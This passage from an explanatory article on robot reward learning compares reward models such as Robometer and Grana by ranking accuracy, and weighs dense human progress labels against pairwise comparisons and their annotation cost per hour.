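| Robometer | progress and comparisons, with failed episodes | 0.643 |
| Robometer | the same, but with the Bradley-Terry formula | 0.325 |
| Grana | progress only, base model similar to Robometer's | 0.519 |
| Grana | progress only, newer base model | 0.529 |
| Grana | the same, after training on human-labelled progress | 0.688 |

(The first version of the Robometer paper gave 0.655 for the full model, and Cao and colleagues use that figure. The main results in the current version give 0.31 and 0.54 for the first two rows.)

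If there are no ties, a tau of 0.292 means that the model puts about 65 per cent of pairs in the right order, and 0.643 means about 82 per cent. Liang and colleagues also trained simulated robots on two unfamiliar tasks, using different versions of the reward model. The robots learned faster with the full version than with progress labels alone, so better ranking seems to lead to better training.

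But neither kind of label in this experiment shows what people can provide. Robometer's progress labels come mostly from elapsed time. The team looked at ten episodes from each data source to see when the task was usually finished, which took about two minutes per source. The score of 0.292 therefore shows what a model can learn from labels based mostly on elapsed time, and human curves might do much better.

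The comparisons were also automatic. Removing those with partly reversed videos lowered the score most, from 0.643 to 0.480. Removing either the pairs of better and worse attempts or the pairs from different tasks lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.59. A team can reverse videos for free, so this result is not a reason to pay people for comparisons.

The way the model used the comparisons mattered even more. Robometer's network takes both videos as input and predicts which is better. When the team had it score each video separately and applied the Bradley-Terry formula, tau was only 0.325, hardly better than with progress alone. This version separated successes from failures better than progress alone did, with an average difference of 0.242 between their final scores compared with 0.075, but it ranked episodes poorly overall. Most reward learning from human comparisons uses that formula, so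 the gain in tau from 0.292 to 0.643 may not carry over.

One clear advantage of comparisons is that they can be used even when elapsed time is a bad measure of progress. This was the case in several datasets, because operators stopped recording at very different times after the robot had finished. Liang and colleagues could still draw comparisons from these datasets, one of which contained more than 108,000 episodes.

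Grana scored 0.688, which shows that a model can rank episodes well without any comparisons. This fits the earlier point about scales, since Grana's annotation rules put every episode on the same scale. But Cao and colleagues also changed the design and training. Those changes must account for much of Grana's lead over Robometer's 0.292, because Grana already scored 0.519 with a base model from the same family as Robometer's and no human-labelled progress. The newer base model added only 0.010.

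Training on human-labelled progress then raised the score from 0.529 to 0.688. This is the best evidence here for dense human labels, although the extra training also added new robot data, which may explain some of the gain. More than half of the gain comes from one collection, where tau rose from 0.389 to 0.917, but Liang and colleagues list only 27 episodes in it.

The lead over Robometer's 0.655 is also fragile, since each model did better on three of the six collections. Weighting the collections by their listed number of episodes, instead of equally, would put Robometer slightly ahead, at about 0.59 to 0.57. Good progress labels and automatic comparisons seem to rank episodes about equally well. They are also compatible, since on another set of simulated tasks Robometer did best when training gave equal weight to both.

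### What an hour of annotation buys

The table estimates what one person could provide in an hour for 20-second episodes. The times for sketches and clips come from the experiments above, and the other times are assumptions. The estimates for comparisons allow for error rates of 10 to 20 per cent, while the estimate for sketches ignores errors, so it is generous.

| Label | Seconds per label | Labels per hour | Bits per hour |
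|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sketch | 60 | 60 | 250 to 1,300 |
| Comparison of two whole episodes | 45 | 80 | 20 to 40 |
| Comparison of two short clips | 4 | 900 | 250 to 480 |
| Success or failure, from the last frame | 5 | 720 | 340 to 720 |

Comparing whole episodes seems inefficient because the annotator has to watch 40 seconds of video to provide less than one bit of information, and the viewing time grows with episode length. Comparing two four-minute assemblies takes eight minutes of viewing, whereas a person can label one of them with Grana's marks in six. Short clips take much less time to compare, and provide about as much information per hour as the lower estimate for sketches. They suit behaviour that a viewer can judge within a second or two, such as walking, but work less well for a weak grip that causes trouble ten seconds later.

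Several methods reduce the effort of collecting comparisons. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues let experts sort similar behaviours into groups and compare whole groups, which produced 86.7 per cent more preferences than comparing pairs. The extra preferences are not all independent, because one mistake about a group affects all its members. A program can also choose which pairs to show. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), Cercola, Capretti and Formentin needed the fewest comparisons in simulated tests when they gave equal weight to choosing strong candidates and choosing pairs whose outcome was uncertain. Christiano and colleagues had found that showing the most uncertain pairs sometimes made results worse.

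The extra information in a dense curve is useful only if it corrects something the reward model still gets wrong. Early in training, when a robot almost never succeeds, comparing two failures or labelling both as failures provides little information. A curve can show that one attempt reached the block and then lost it. Curves are also more useful when episodes are long, progress is visible on the screen, and the instructions tie heights on the curve to specific events so that annotators share a scale.

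Later, most episodes may end in success, and their progress curves will look nearly the same. If annotators only need to judge which of two finished folds is neater, they can compare the last frames in a few seconds, without a scale. Comparisons are also safer if many annotators each work briefly and there is no time to train them, or if a task has no natural notion of progress.

A team can also use comparisons to link the curves of different episodes. Linking 60 sketched episodes takes at least 59 comparisons, or about 44 minutes if annotators watch both episodes in full. They could often compare only the final frames, which would take a few minutes. A green zone already puts finished episodes at the same height, so these comparisons are better used on failures and partial successes, where annotators' scales differ most.
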